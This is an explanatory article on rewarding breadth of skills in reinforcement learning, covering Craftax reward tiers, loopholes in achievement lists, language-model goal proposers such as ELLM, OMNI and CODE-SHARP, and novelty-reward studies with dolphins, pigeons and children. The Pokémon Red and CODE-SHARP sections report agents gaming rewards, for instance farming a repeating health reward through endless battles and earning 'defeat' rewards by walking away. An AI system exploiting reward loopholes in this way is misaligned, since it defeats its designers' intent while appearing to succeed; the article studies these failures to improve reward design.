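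The larger rewards for advanced and very advanced achievements had no visible effect. If an agent had a 70% chance of surviving each of the eight orc fights on the first dungeon floor, independently of the others, it would survive all eight only 6% of the time. Although the reward tiers account for danger, few agents get far enough to learn what lies below, so the rewards there can't influence them.

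### The cost of unequal rewards

With tiers, the return no longer roughly equals the number of achievements. In Craftax, an agent that completes all 25 basic achievements earns 25 points, while one that completes only 16 achievements, ten basic and six intermediate, earns 28. The tiers encourage agents to go deeper at the expense of breadth.

Matthews and colleagues' agents became less successful at defeating zombies during training. The drop was largest for the agent with memory, which also earned the most reward. Zombies live only on the surface, and Matthews and colleagues explain that the stronger agents gave up small rewards there for larger ones underground.

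Discounting can make it sensible to ignore a reward. Suppose an agent is about to enter a dungeon where it expects to earn 3 points, after discounting, and could first spend 20 steps hunting a zombie for 1 point. Hunting delays all the rewards by 20 steps, which multiplies their value by about 0.82, so the total is 0.82 × (1 + 3), or about 3.3, which is more than 3. If each dungeon reward is three times as large, going straight down earns 9, while hunting first earns 0.82 × (1 + 9), or about 8.2, so the agent should skip the zombie. Without discounting, a safe hunt would always be worth 20 steps, because an episode of Craftax can last 100,000.

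Agents can also neglect easy achievements when all rewards are equal. In Naderi and colleagues' experiment, the success rate for waking up after sleep fell from 91.9% after 1 million steps to 83.0% after 100 million, while the agent was learning to make iron tools. It returned to 91.7% after 100 billion steps. These figures come from one training run, but they show that unequal rewards may not be the only reason for the decline in zombie hunting.

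The agent with memory also entirely ignored the achievement for eating a plant. Matthews and colleagues describe this as perhaps the hardest achievement in the original Crafter, but it is now in the basic tier and earns 1 point, the same as collecting wood. Simpler achievements, such as eating a snail or opening a chest, earn 3. Waiting for the plant also delays the journey underground.

It is unclear whether the agent was right to ignore the plant. The E3B agents had more success with plants, but their overall return was lower, so their results don't answer the question. A direct test would be to raise the reward for eating a plant and change nothing else. If the agent began to eat plants, the original reward was too small. If it still never did, it had probably not learned how, or the larger reward was still too far in the future.

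### A Minecraft agent that kept its old habits

A small research project in 2025 illustrates how hard it can be to explain an ignored reward. The researchers started with OpenAI's Minecraft agent, which had learned from online videos, and trained it further with new rewards. They ran three experiments:

| Aim | Rewards and penalties | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make an iron sword | Rewards for different materials in each of five phases; −0.1 per game tick, −50 for dying | No meaningful progress; the agent kept its old behaviour or wandered at random |
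| Collect items | 1 for common items, 5 for items such as coal, 25 for rare ones; nothing for survival | The agent gathered items but died from hunger or at night |
| Explore and survive | 2 for each new area of 4 by 4 blocks, 100 for a new type of landscape, 0.0002 per step alive; −2 per point of damage, −300 for dying | The agent reached new areas and avoided monsters, drowning and falls |

The researchers suggest that the agent in the iron sword experiment contained a *mesa-optimizer*, a network that had developed its own goal during training. On this view, the agent's goal was to imitate human players, and it kept pursuing that goal instead of the new rewards.

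A simpler explanation is that the agents had too little experience. Each phase lasted 10,000 ticks, or about eight minutes of game time, in ten copies of the game. Even if every copy ran for the full time, the five phases total only 500,000 steps. OpenAI used about 16.8 billion frames to train its agent to make a diamond pickaxe. The researchers themselves note that an agent is very unlikely to stumble on the necessary actions by chance. In the exploration experiment, by contrast, an agent could earn a reward just by walking a few blocks.

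How well this explains the failure depends on the agent's starting point, which the researchers describe in two ways. In one place, they say it had already trained to make a diamond pickaxe. OpenAI's version of that agent usually made an iron pickaxe, so iron should not have been rare. Elsewhere, they say they started with a version that had learned only from videos, including videos of the early game. That version would hardly ever have made anything from iron.

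The training method could also have produced both kinds of failure. Like OpenAI, the researchers penalised the agent for departing from its earlier policy. If this penalty is too strong, the agent keeps its old habits, and if it is too weak, the agent can still forget skills. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) found in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* that agents often get worse at the parts of a game they don't visit early in the new training, even if they used to play them well. In NetHack, a complex dungeon game, standard methods for preserving skills helped them raise the best score for a neural network from about 5,000 to over 10,000. The random wandering in Minecraft may have been forgetting of this kind. The Minecraft researchers tried penalties of very different strengths without success, so one badly chosen value is probably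 not the whole explanation. But if the agent had too little time to learn, changing the penalty's strength wouldn't have helped.

The rewards may have made matters worse. The agent lost 0.1 per tick, so staying alive for 500 ticks, or 25 seconds, carried the same penalty as dying. If death ends the episode, an agent that is unlikely to earn anything soon gets a higher return by dying quickly, much like the Crafter agent that walked into lava. The researchers don't report that the agent tried to die, but the time penalty gave it little reason to survive a long search for iron. In the exploration experiment, the penalties favoured survival much more strongly, since the penalty for dying equalled the reward for finding 150 new areas.

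There is too little evidence to choose between these explanations. The researchers mostly describe the agents' behaviour instead of giving success rates, and they say they lacked time for a thorough evaluation. The three experiments differed in their rewards, their penalties and possibly their starting agents, so comparing them does not isolate a cause. The success with exploration is evidence against a fixed inner goal that overrides any new reward, because an agent with similar pretraining changed its behaviour once rewards were easy to reach.

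A better test for an inner goal would block the agent's usual way of reaching it. For example, an agent pursuing diamonds should look for another route to them, while one that had only learned habits would tend to repeat the same actions.

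## Trivial accomplishments and loopholes in the list

A one-time reward stops an agent from earning more by repeating an accomplishment, but only if the repetitions count as the same accomplishment. If every variant counts as new, the agent can collect variants instead. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 for each of ten carpet colours and 1 for an advanced tool. The carpets are worth 10 in total, although making a new colour takes hardly any new skill. If a carpet takes 20 steps to make and the tool takes 400, carpets give 20 times as much reward per step.

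With only ten colours, the agent eventually runs out of new carpets to make. In an episode of 1,000 steps, it can make all ten carpets and the tool in 600 steps, so the carpets only delay the tool. But if the list also distinguishes ten patterns, there are 100 different carpets, which would take 2,000 steps to make. The agent then earns 50 by making only carpets and 31 by making the tool and spending the rest of its time on carpets, so it has as little reason to stop making carpets as the boat in CoastRunners had to leave its lagoon.

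### Coarse and fine lists

A designer can avoid this by counting all carpets as one accomplishment. Applying the same rule to pickaxes would be a mistake, because an iron pickaxe is much harder to make than a wooden one and lets the agent mine diamonds.

| List | Ten colours of carpet | Wood, stone and iron pickaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse: one reward per type of object | 1 | 1 |
| Fine: one reward per variant | 10 | 3 |
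| What the designer probably wants | 1 | 3 |

Neither rule produces the last row, because the designer has to know that colour is superficial in this game and material is not. Quantity is superficial in some cases but not in others. An agent usually learns nothing from gathering a second piece of wood, but it can't make Crafter's tools if it never gathers more than one.

Writing such a list by hand is manageable for 22 achievements. For larger games, researchers have tried using a formula or a language model to determine what counts as new, but both approaches have produced their own loopholes.

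### The noisy television

The simplest automatic rule, rewarding whatever looks new or surprising, fails when an agent can watch television static. Even a screen of 10 by 10 black or white dots has 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures, about 10³⁰, so an agent with a one-time reward for each picture could keep collecting rewards throughout training with almost no chance of seeing a repeat.

Rewarding surprise has a similar flaw. Many exploration bonuses reward the agent for errors in predicting what happens next. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) explains that this fails when events are random, because even an agent with a perfect model of the game can't predict them. Its expected reward equals the *entropy* of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is. If a television switches at random among 16 equally likely channels, the agent earns an average of log₂ 16 = 4 bits per switch,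 while a familiar wall earns it nothing. A one-time reward for each channel would run out once the agent had seen all 16, but the reward for surprise continues indefinitely. A poor learning algorithm or a limited view of the game can cause the same problem without true randomness, by making ordinary events just as unpredictable.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) measured the distraction in a small world of rooms, one with a noisy television. A PPO agent with an RND bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained to reach a specified goal. It also visited 91% of the 371 possible states, compared with 36% for the other agent, but many of these states came from the television and were useless. In this small world, adding the television lowered the success rate only modestly, by about 11% for the agent with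 the bonus and 8% for the other.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the prediction-error bonus and the noisy TV problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. It traces a first remedy to the same work, which was to reward errors only if they get smaller over time. Errors in predicting static never shrink, so they earn no reward. A later method ignored everything the agent could not influence. It failed when researchers gave the agent a remote control, because the random channels then resulted from the agent's own actions.

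*Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes a new version of the 1991 remedy but still describes reliable exploration near such distractions as an open problem. Rewarding progress also deals only with variety that the agent can't learn. An agent can learn carpets in 100 designs, so it could keep making progress on them for a long time.

### Pokémon Red

*Pokémon Red*, a 1996 game for the Game Boy, shows what happens when several reward rules operate side by side. The player explores a large map, catches creatures and trains them to fight, and has to beat a series of gym leaders. Peter Whidden's 2023 video of an agent learning the game drew more than 7.5 million views. Whidden then worked with Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, on agents that played roughly the first fifth of the game. These agents earned four kinds of reward:

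| What the agent does | Reward | On repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Completes an event, such as beating a trainer or advancing a quest | 2 | None for the same event |
| Steps on a new position on the map | 0.005 | None until the next episode |
| Restores its creatures' health | 2.5 for one creature's full health, less for part of it | Full reward every time |
| Raises the total level of its creatures | 0.5 per level up to a total of 22 | 0.125 for each further level |

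Reaching a new position is the trivial accomplishment here, and its reward can be too small or too large. With no reward for new positions, the agent visited only 35 of them and made no progress. At the standard reward of 0.005, 400 new positions were worth as much as one event. When Pleines and colleagues raised the reward tenfold, 40 were enough, and the agents avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking. They visited about 3,284 positions per episode, worth as much as 82 events, but beat the first gym leader only 4% of the time. The standard agent beat him 99% of the time and also visited more positions, perhaps because each completed event made the episode longer.

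The worst exploit came from the health reward, the only one that repeats in full. Agents that began with Bulbasaur, a creature that can drain an opponent's health, sought out wild Zubats, which can do the same. The two creatures kept each other alive in nearly endless battles, and the agent collected a reward whenever its own creature recovered health. Other agents fought near the starting town and had the player's mother heal their creatures. Unlike Crafter, this reward system had no penalty for losing health, which would have canceled the gains.

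| Agent | New positions | Heals | Reached the second gym's city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, starting with Squirtle | 4,275 | 13 | 85% |
| Tenfold reward for new positions | 3,284 | 0 | 0% |
| Starting with Bulbasaur | 2,283 | 399 | 0% |
| Starting with Bulbasaur, no health reward | 4,787 | 9 | 26% |
| Skilled human players | 1,997 | 23 | 100% |

The figures vary a lot between runs, but the gap between 13 and 399 heals is too large to be noise. Deleting the health reward helped the Bulbasaur agents but generally lowered performance, because agents stopped visiting the healing centres, which are also where a defeated player restarts.

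The event list was too coarse in places. Beating a gym leader earned a reward of 2, the same as accepting a potion from a bystander, and agents often skipped the second gym leader. Agents that could choose their first creature always took Charmander, although Squirtle does best against the first gym leader. Every choice earned the same reward, and Charmander was one step closer.

Later developers had similar trouble. *PokeRL* (2026) describes agents that exploited extra rewards by walking in loops, pressed the same button repeatedly, or wandered around one small area. In response, it adjusts the rewards and also builds loop detection, penalties for repeated button presses and a memory of visited places into the game environment. Pleines and colleagues suspect that refining the rewards further would create new loopholes.

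### Goals suggested by a language model

A language model has read a great deal about what people do with trees, cows and pickaxes. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, used this knowledge to write the list while the agent plays. Their method, ELLM, works as follows:

1. A program describes the agent's surroundings, inventory and condition in words.
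2. A language model reads the description and suggests goals, such as "chop tree".
3. The method removes goals that the agent has already achieved in the current episode.
4. The agent acts, and another program describes what it did.
5. A second language model measures how similar this description is to each remaining goal. If the best match is close enough, the agent earns a reward equal to the similarity.

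Step 3 limits this reward to once per episode. The test used a version of Crafter with 260 actions instead of 17. Most of the actions were nonsense, such as "drink furnace", so the agent had many trivial accomplishments to choose from.

Two of the comparison agents earned each reward only once per episode and differed in which goals were on their lists. The first had a list of only sensible goals and unlocked about nine of Crafter's achievements per episode. The second could earn a reward for any combination of verb and object, including drinking a tree, as long as it stood in front of the right object, and it unlocked fewer than three. Rewarding empty accomplishments therefore led the second agent to unlock far fewer useful ones. ELLM unlocked about six without access to Crafter's list, while RND and another novelty method also stayed below three.

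About 65% of the language model's suggestions were sensible and possible, but 32.4% of the goals that earned a reward defied common sense, such as mining grass. The agent could earn rewards for these because the method checked only whether it had tried the action in front of the right object. The model also never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which an agent needs before it can mine stone. Leaving out a goal like this can do more harm than the time wasted on pointless ones, because it can block everything that depends on the missing step.

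Matching by similarity created another loophole. When Du and colleagues replaced the program in step 4 with a trained network that wrote freer descriptions, chopping a tree often also earned the reward for chopping grass because the two descriptions were so similar. One accomplishment could therefore be rewarded several times under different descriptions. Performance fell, but the agent still learned reasonably well.

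Du and colleagues also tested the effect of removing only step 3, which the other studies of breadth did not do. When the same goal could earn a reward repeatedly, the agent learned to repeat a small set of easy goals and failed to explore. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) reports a similar result in Crafter for a different agent that also followed a language model's suggestions. That agent's performance dropped significantly when the same goal could earn a reward more than once.

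These are the most direct tests of the one-time rule, and both favour it. They used goals from a language model instead of Crafter's own list, so the size of the effect may not carry over to that list. They compared one-time rewards only with fully repeating ones, not with rewards that halve each time.

### A judge of what is interesting

ELLM checks whether a goal makes sense in the current situation, but not whether it would teach the agent anything new. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) addresses that second question. It starts from the learning-progress curriculum of the Minecraft item-collecting experiment. That curriculum can get stuck on endless small variations. The paper's example is rearranging silverware, where five pieces in five places allow 120 arrangements and an agent could make progress on each.

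OMNI adds a language model as a judge:

1. The curriculum gives each task a weight according to the agent's recent progress on it.
2. The judge receives a list of tasks the agent already does well, and labels the other tasks as interesting or boring.
3. The method multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.
4. The agent practises tasks drawn in proportion to these weights.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues took 15 Crafter tasks unrelated to survival and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, from two to ten, and 1,023 impossible ones. The boring tasks would take up 86% of the practice if all 105 possible tasks showed equal progress, and 0.6% if the judge labelled them all correctly.

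| How the method chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | All possible tasks learned, of 105 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| By learning progress and the judge | 14 | 82 | 78% |

A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20%, and the figures are medians over ten runs. The agent with the judge also learned more of the boring tasks, about 68 of the 90 compared with 46, even though it rarely practised them. An agent that can make an iron pickaxe can probably also collect six pieces of wood when asked. The result suggests that practising variants was largely a waste of time, even for learning the variants themselves.

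The judge's instructions made the test easier. They contained three worked examples about quantities, one of which marked collecting two or three pieces of wood as boring for an agent that could already collect one, and the boring tasks in the test were of exactly this type. Zhang and colleagues also tried synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", and combinations of two known tasks. OMNI again did significantly better than the curriculum alone. In the original test and in a second game, it did almost as well as a version with a perfect judge.

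In these experiments the agent did not choose its own tasks, so it couldn't seek out easy variants for their rewards as the carpet maker does. The variants took up training time instead. This harms breadth in a similar way, but the remedy changes how tasks are chosen without changing the reward.

A judge can't look at every task at once when the supply is unlimited. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a successor in which language models write new tasks and game worlds in code, therefore adds a second check. After a model writes a task, the method retrieves the most similar tasks from its archive, and a judge decides whether the new one is different enough to be interesting. This relies on the observation that language models are often better at evaluating ideas than at producing good ones.

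### CODE-SHARP and its growing archive

*CODE-SHARP* goes further than OMNI by letting a language model write the accomplishments as working reward programs. Each program tests for success and links every requirement to an existing skill, as in the arrow-crafting example. The agent earns a reward for each skill it completes on the way to its target.

New skills have to pass several checks before they enter the archive:

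1. A language model proposes ten skills, using the current archive, a list of failed proposals and randomly chosen categories that encourage variety.
2. A language model turns the proposals into code.
3. A judge selects at most two. It checks that the code is correct, that the agent could plausibly learn the skill, and that the skill differs from those in the archive.
4. A copy of the agent trains with the new skills. A skill enters the archive only if its success rate rises by more than five percentage points.

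The last check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It rejects skills that are too hard, and it should also reject variants that the agent can already perform, since a success rate of 98% can't rise by five points. Some variants could still get through, because an agent that makes red carpets may need practice to learn that a new skill's name refers to making blue ones.

The main experiment used Craftax-Classic, with 100 million training steps and five runs. None of the methods was given Crafter's list of 22 achievements. The table shows how often agents succeeded at an achievement when asked for it. The repertoire was counted from the published success rates.

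| | ELLM | OMNI | CODE-SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median success rate | 8.1% | 15.8% | 94.8% |
| Average success rate | 39.8% | 39.2% | 67.2% |
| Repertoire at 10% success | 10 | 11 | 18 |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 0% | 0% | 94.7% |
| Collect a diamond | 0% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Defeat a zombie | 97.3% | 86.3% | 13.5% |
| Wake up after sleep | 85.0% | 0.3% | 0% |

CODE-SHARP's median success rate is six times as high, which the paper emphasises, but its average is 1.7 times as high. The median exaggerates the difference because more than half of CODE-SHARP's success rates are close to 100%. CODE-SHARP was far better at long chains of tools and worse at several simple things, including sleeping and placing a stone, which it never did when asked. Its archive may not have contained suitable skills for these tasks.

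In a longer run on the full version of Craftax, the method produced about 90 skills. Two of them, walking to the edge of a lit area and placing a torch there, look trivial. But the agent learned to explore a dark floor from the two together, because each new torch moved the edge further out.

### When a condition becomes true

A reward program usually tests the state of the game, such as whether a plate is in the sink. An accomplishment is an event, such as putting the plate there, so testing only the state can create loopholes. If the plate is already in the sink when the episode begins, an agent that does nothing passes the test. If the program gives a reward at every step on which the test succeeds, the agent collects rewards repeatedly for the same plate.

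This problem arose in *CODE-SHARP*, which used AI2-THOR, a realistic simulation of household rooms with no built-in list of achievements. The researchers wrote 98 kitchen achievements before the first run and defined each as a condition on the simulated objects. An achievement counts only if its condition changes from false to true during the episode, and they left out any that the kitchen already satisfied at the start. By this measure, CODE-SHARP had an average success rate of 56.1%, compared with 22.0% for ELLM and 20.1% for OMNI.

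This rule alone would not be enough for a reward, because an agent could repeatedly open and close a fridge, and the condition "the fridge is open" would become true each time it opened. The designer also has to record that the agent has already been rewarded for opening the fridge, or use something like the Minecraft experiment's guard against dropping an item and picking it up again.

A change from false to true also doesn't show whether the agent caused it. Some of CODE-SHARP's programs in Craftax-Classic counted a monster as defeated when it disappeared. But monsters also disappear when out of the agent's sight, so an agent could earn the reward by walking away. This may help explain why the agent defeated zombies so rarely.

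### What the remedies leave open

Grouping variants is the most direct remedy, and it works well when the designer understands the game. A milder form gives a smaller reward for each new item in the group. If the first carpet earns 1 and each new colour earns half as much as the last, ten colours earn just under 2 in total instead of 10. The agent still has a small incentive to try another colour, in case the difference matters. But the same rule would give only 0.25 for the iron pickaxe if the designer grouped it with the wood and stone ones.

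A list can keep the variants and give harder items larger rewards to try to make the agent prefer them. The agent could make 20 carpets in the time needed for the advanced tool, so the tool's reward has to be more than 20 to make it the better choice while new carpets remain. The highest reward in Craftax is only eight times the lowest. The right reward for an item also depends on everything else on the list, as the tenfold reward in *Pokémon Red* showed.

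CODE-SHARP sets each skill's reward automatically by dividing 1 by the agent's success rate, up to a maximum of 10. The reward is about 2 for a skill that works half the time and about 10 for one that works a tenth of the time. In tests without the method's special rule for choosing targets, this scaling raised the average benchmark score from 21.2 to 31.9. But it rewards difficulty, and a pointless task can be as difficult as a useful one. Withdrawing the reward for learned items, as in the Minecraft experiment, has the same limitation when every variant has its own entry in the list.

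A judge of interest can recognise that colours are superficial without a separate rule for each kind of object. Its errors then become part of the reward. An audit in *CODE-SHARP* found the following:

| Share of skills | Craftax-Classic | XLand-MiniGrid | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates that the judge admitted | 0% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Admitted skills with a faulty success test | 9.6% | 0% | 0% |
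| Skills that the judge accepted but the training check rejected | 7.1% | 11.7% | 18.9% |

The count of duplicates covers only skills with the same success test, conditions and prerequisites, so two skills with the same goal but different prerequisites count as different. The audit did not measure the number of near-duplicates, which is the most important number for the problem of trivial variants. Wrongly rejected skills are even harder to detect than trivial ones that were accepted, because they leave no trace in the agent's behaviour. A judge with conventional taste could easily have rejected walking to the edge of the torchlight, for example.

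The judge is also limited to what it learned in training. When the researchers withheld Craftax's source code, the language model used Minecraft's recipes, which differ from Craftax's, and never wrote a working skill for iron tools.

People can catch many of these mistakes. The researchers found the faulty monster tests by matching each skill by hand with a correct version of its success test, which is practical for an archive of 90 skills. Checking what agents do takes much longer, and Pleines and colleagues considered a manual review of thousands of episodes beyond the scope of their study. Reading the list alone would probably not have revealed their worst loophole, since a reward for restoring health looks harmless until an agent finds an opponent that can keep a battle going.

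## The same rule with animals and children

Decades before Crafter, animal trainers and psychologists tried rewarding behaviour only when it was new. Most Crafter agents begin with random actions, but these learners already had a repertoire and could fall back on familiar behaviour. The experiments differ mainly in when a repeated behaviour can earn another reward:

| Learner | What earns a reward | When the same behaviour can earn again |
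|---|---|---|
| Crafter agent | The first occurrence of an achievement in an episode | In the next episode |
| Rough-toothed dolphins, 1969 | A movement that earned nothing in earlier sessions, as often as the animal repeats it in the current one | Never, according to the plan |
| Preschool children, 1973 | The first appearance of a block form in a session | In the next session |
| Pigeons, 1985 | A sequence of pecks that differs from the last *n* | After *n* other sequences |
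| Bottlenose dolphins, 2014 | A behaviour the dolphin has not yet used in the session | In the next session |

The 1969 rule is almost the reverse of Crafter's. A dolphin could earn fish for repeating a new movement throughout one session, but not in later sessions.

### Two dolphins in Hawaii

The 1969 experiment grew out of a public show. Karen Pryor, the head trainer at Sea Life Park in Hawaii, wanted to show audiences the first step in training a dolphin, which is rewarding something the animal does unprompted. *The Creative Dolphin Climbs the Semiotic Scaffolding* (Guddemi, 2023) retells the story from Pryor's 1975 book. A rough-toothed dolphin named Malia waited for a cue, got none, and slapped her tail in annoyance. The trainers gave her a fish, and she slapped her tail for the rest of the show. At the next show, the trainers did not reward tail slaps. Malia eventually threw herself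 out of the water and landed on her side, and the trainers gave her fish for that movement instead.

After 14 shows in three days, the trainers were running out of ordinary movements to reward. In the fifteenth, Malia picked up speed, rolled onto her back and coasted about 15 feet with her tail in the air. In later shows she leapt upside down, swam in a corkscrew and drew lines in the silt with her fin.

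The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who worked at a neighbouring institute, urged the trainers to repeat the procedure and record it properly. Pryor, Richard Haag and Joseph O'Reilly did so with a younger female dolphin named Hou, and published the results in 1969 as *The Creative Porpoise* (trainers then called dolphins porpoises too). They planned to reward a different type of movement in each session, blowing a whistle as Hou made the movement and then giving her a fish.

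Pryor and Chase (2014), in *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior*, explain that any movement outside the animal's normal swimming could qualify. The trainer had to decide during the movement. One observer watched from above the water and another through the glass below, and a shared tape recorded their comments and the whistle. The definition doesn't specify how much a movement has to differ from earlier ones, and the trainers sometimes rewarded a refinement of an old movement.

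### Hou's training

Hou usually began a session with whatever had earned her fish in the last one. When that failed, she tended to swim in circles. In one early session, the trainers stopped rewarding a plain leap. Hou began to re-enter the water upside down, turn over, swim in a large circle and leap again in front of the trainer. She did this 25 times in 12.5 minutes, then stopped and laid her head against the edge of the pool.

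The trainers couldn't keep strictly to their plan. To break up the circling, they sometimes *shaped* a movement, rewarding small steps towards a result they had in mind. They sometimes rewarded a shaped movement once more in the next session so that it would not disappear, and rewarded older behaviours to keep Hou responding. They also gave her fish she had not earned, without blowing the whistle. Bateson later recalled that the scientists objected, and that the trainer replied that she would otherwise lose the porpoise.

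In session 15, Hou tried three behaviours that had worked before, without success. She went back to circling but added a tail slap, which earned a fish, and then slapped her tail 17 times around the tank. Session 16 began ten minutes later. Hou was very active as soon as the trainer appeared, and during the session she performed eight types of behaviour, four of them new:

- a somersault in mid-air around the long axis of her body, which she did 44 times
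- a tail slap while upside down
- a sideways swipe with the tail
- a spin in the air around the short axis of her body

Hou kept producing new movements in later sessions. Pryor and Chase place the burst on the 16th day of training, but at two or three sessions a day, session 16 would have come after about a week. Training ended after 33 sessions because her movements had become too complex for the trainers to tell apart and describe.

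### Whether the trainers rewarded novelty

Bateson thought that both dolphins had learned something about sessions in general, namely that each one required something different. They could not have learned this from a single session, because getting a fish for a tail slap wrongly suggests that tail slaps will work next time. They had to compare several sessions.

Holth (2012) argues in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited* that a close reading of the original report casts doubt on the common view that the experiment shows how to reinforce novelty directly. Each fish followed a particular movement, which suggests a simpler explanation. When a familiar movement stops earning fish (*extinction*), an animal's behaviour becomes more variable. The trainer rewards one of the variations and later stops rewarding that one too. This can produce a series of new movements even if the animal never learns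 that novelty earns the reward.

Parts of Hou's record fit this explanation. She first entered the water upside down while her plain leap was going unrewarded. Her return to three old behaviours in session 15 looks like *resurgence*, in which previously rewarded behaviours come back when a more recent one stops being rewarded. *Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires* (Epstein, 1987) lists the 1969 experiment among the evidence for this effect. The count of new movements also includes some that the trainers taught. *Creative Dolphins* (Pryor, 2020) reproduces a figure from the 1969 paper that shows four "novel" behaviours, including the tailwalk, which was taught by shaping.

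The opening of session 16 is harder to explain by extinction alone, because Hou was active and inventive before the trainers had withheld anything in that session. But her three failed attempts were still recent, and one session with one animal and no comparison animal can't settle the question. Malia's breakthrough at a similar point is a second case, but the account comes from memory, and its details have changed. In Pryor's 2020 version, the upside-down glide comes about a minute after the first unrewarded tail slap, instead of at the fifteenth show.

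The effect of extinction is not fully understood either. Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell (2010) accept that pigeons, rats and people vary their behaviour more when rewards stop, but point out that stopping rewards changes several things at once, including what the animal expects and how fast it responds. Researchers have also usually measured variation in the same behaviour they had been rewarding. For example, rats that have learned to enter only the odd-numbered arms of a maze may enter the even-numbered arms more often when rewards stop, simply because they no longer have a reason to avoid them.

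### Pigeons and the lag rule

A better test requires behaviour that a machine can record and a comparison in which variety doesn't affect the reward. Page and Neuringer ran such experiments with pigeons in 1985. A pigeon pecked eight times, each time on a left or right key, so there were 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences. Under the *lag* rule, it received food only if its sequence differed from each of its last *n* sequences.

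In the comparison condition, the pigeons received food equally often, whatever they pecked. They repeated themselves much more than under the lag rule. Unpredictable rewards can make behaviour more variable, but both conditions had them, so they can't explain the difference. According to *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, raising *n* from 5 to 25 also increased the share of different sequences, though the share fell slightly between 25 and 50.

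An earlier experiment by Barry Schwartz had seemed to show that rewards could not produce variety. His pigeons had to move a light from one corner of a grid to the opposite corner, which took exactly four pecks on each of two keys. A fifth peck on either key ended the attempt. Even when Schwartz required the pigeons to vary their route, they settled into fixed patterns.

Page and Neuringer blamed the limit of four pecks per side. Only 70 of the 256 possible sequences have four pecks on each side, so a pigeon pecking at random would break the limit 73% of the time. When they compared rules with and without this limit, the pigeons earned significantly more food without it, although the share of different sequences was nearly the same. Schwartz's rule had therefore penalised pigeons for a kind of variation as well as repetition.

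A pigeon can usually satisfy a lag rule by pecking at random, without a good memory. With *n* = 50, random pecking would avoid repeating any of the last 50 sequences with a probability of (255/256)⁵⁰, or about 82%. With *n* = 5, the probability is about 98%. Random pecking works because there are many sequences and all are equally easy. Randomness would work far less well in Crafter, where random actions almost never lead to an iron pickaxe.

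### How the lag rule produces variety

Researchers have repeatedly cited these experiments as proof that rewards can strengthen variability itself, as Holth (2012) notes in *Variability as an Operant?*. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* offers another explanation, in which food and extinction alternate:

1. After receiving food, the pigeon tends to repeat some of the pecks it has just made.
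2. The lag rule withholds food for a repeated sequence.
3. The lack of food makes the pigeon's pecking more variable.
4. A less common pattern earns food, and the cycle starts again.

In the comparison condition, a repeated sequence still sometimes earned food, so step 2 was missing. The comparison shows that the lag rule increases variety, but it can't show whether the pigeons learned to vary or extinction kept disrupting their habits.

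Closer analysis of the pecks gives some support to the second possibility. After food, pigeons tended to start the next sequence on the key they had pecked last, and after a failed sequence they tended to switch. In another experiment, pigeons had to produce four acceptable sequences for one reward, and the third and fourth were less varied, even though accuracy in most trained behaviour improves as the reward gets closer.

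However, in one session with *n* = 5, every sequence earned food, so extinction could hardly have been at work. The review's answer is that extinction may matter mainly while a pigeon is learning, and that after long practice a pigeon can cycle through a few sequences in a fixed order. Other researchers did see such cycles, but with sequences of four pecks, so this explanation is only a possibility for sequences of eight.

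A designer who wants variety doesn't need to know which explanation is right. A policy gradient agent could become more varied in much the way the review describes, without representing novelty. The difference would matter in a new game, where an agent that had learned to try new things would have an advantage over one that had only stopped repeating particular actions.

### Praise for new block forms

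Goetz and Baer's 1973 experiment comes closest to Crafter's rule. They watched three preschool girls build with blocks and counted the different forms in each session. At first the girls built only a few. When an adult showed approval for only the first appearance of each form in a session, the number of different forms rose. When the adult instead showed approval only for repeats, the number fell.

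The same kind of reward therefore increased or reduced variety depending on which occurrences earned it. This is close to the comparison that researchers have not yet made with Crafter's own list, but the second rule was not an ordinary repeating reward. An ordinary repeating reward is also given for the first occurrence, so it would have let a child earn approval by building either new forms or old ones. Under Goetz and Baer's second rule, a new form earned nothing until the child built it again.

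*Generalization Characteristics of Form Diversity and Novel Form Production Among Preschool Children* describes a similar experiment with four children, who also used Lego, pens and paint. Adults praised each form the first time it appeared in a session, and also demonstrated forms that nobody had produced during the study. The children made a greater variety of forms, including more that they had never made in earlier sessions. The greater variety carried over to other materials, including quite different ones. But because the adults also demonstrated forms, the children may have learned partly by watching. Approval can also reveal to a child what the adult hopes for, which a number added to an agent's return does not.

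### Dolphins that must not repeat themselves

Later dolphin trainers mostly used an easier rule, which counts any behaviour the dolphin has not yet used in the session. Kuczaj and Eskelinen (2014), in *The "Creative Dolphin" Revisited*, taught this rule to three male bottlenose dolphins. In the tests, a trainer kept giving the same hand signal until the dolphin repeated a behaviour or the trainer stopped.

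Lawrence, Borger-Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the Effects of Applied Learning Principles on the "Create" Response*, analysed a separate set of 119 trials with each of the same dolphins. The last column of the table comes from their study and the rest from Kuczaj and Eskelinen:

| Dolphin | Sessions needed to learn the rule | Average number of behaviours per trial | Longest run without a repeat | Different behaviours over 119 trials |
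|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonz | 69 | 7.2 | 15 | 28 |
| Kimbit | 74 | Between 5 and 6 | 15 | 22 |
| Leo | 69 | 9.6 | 24 | 39 |

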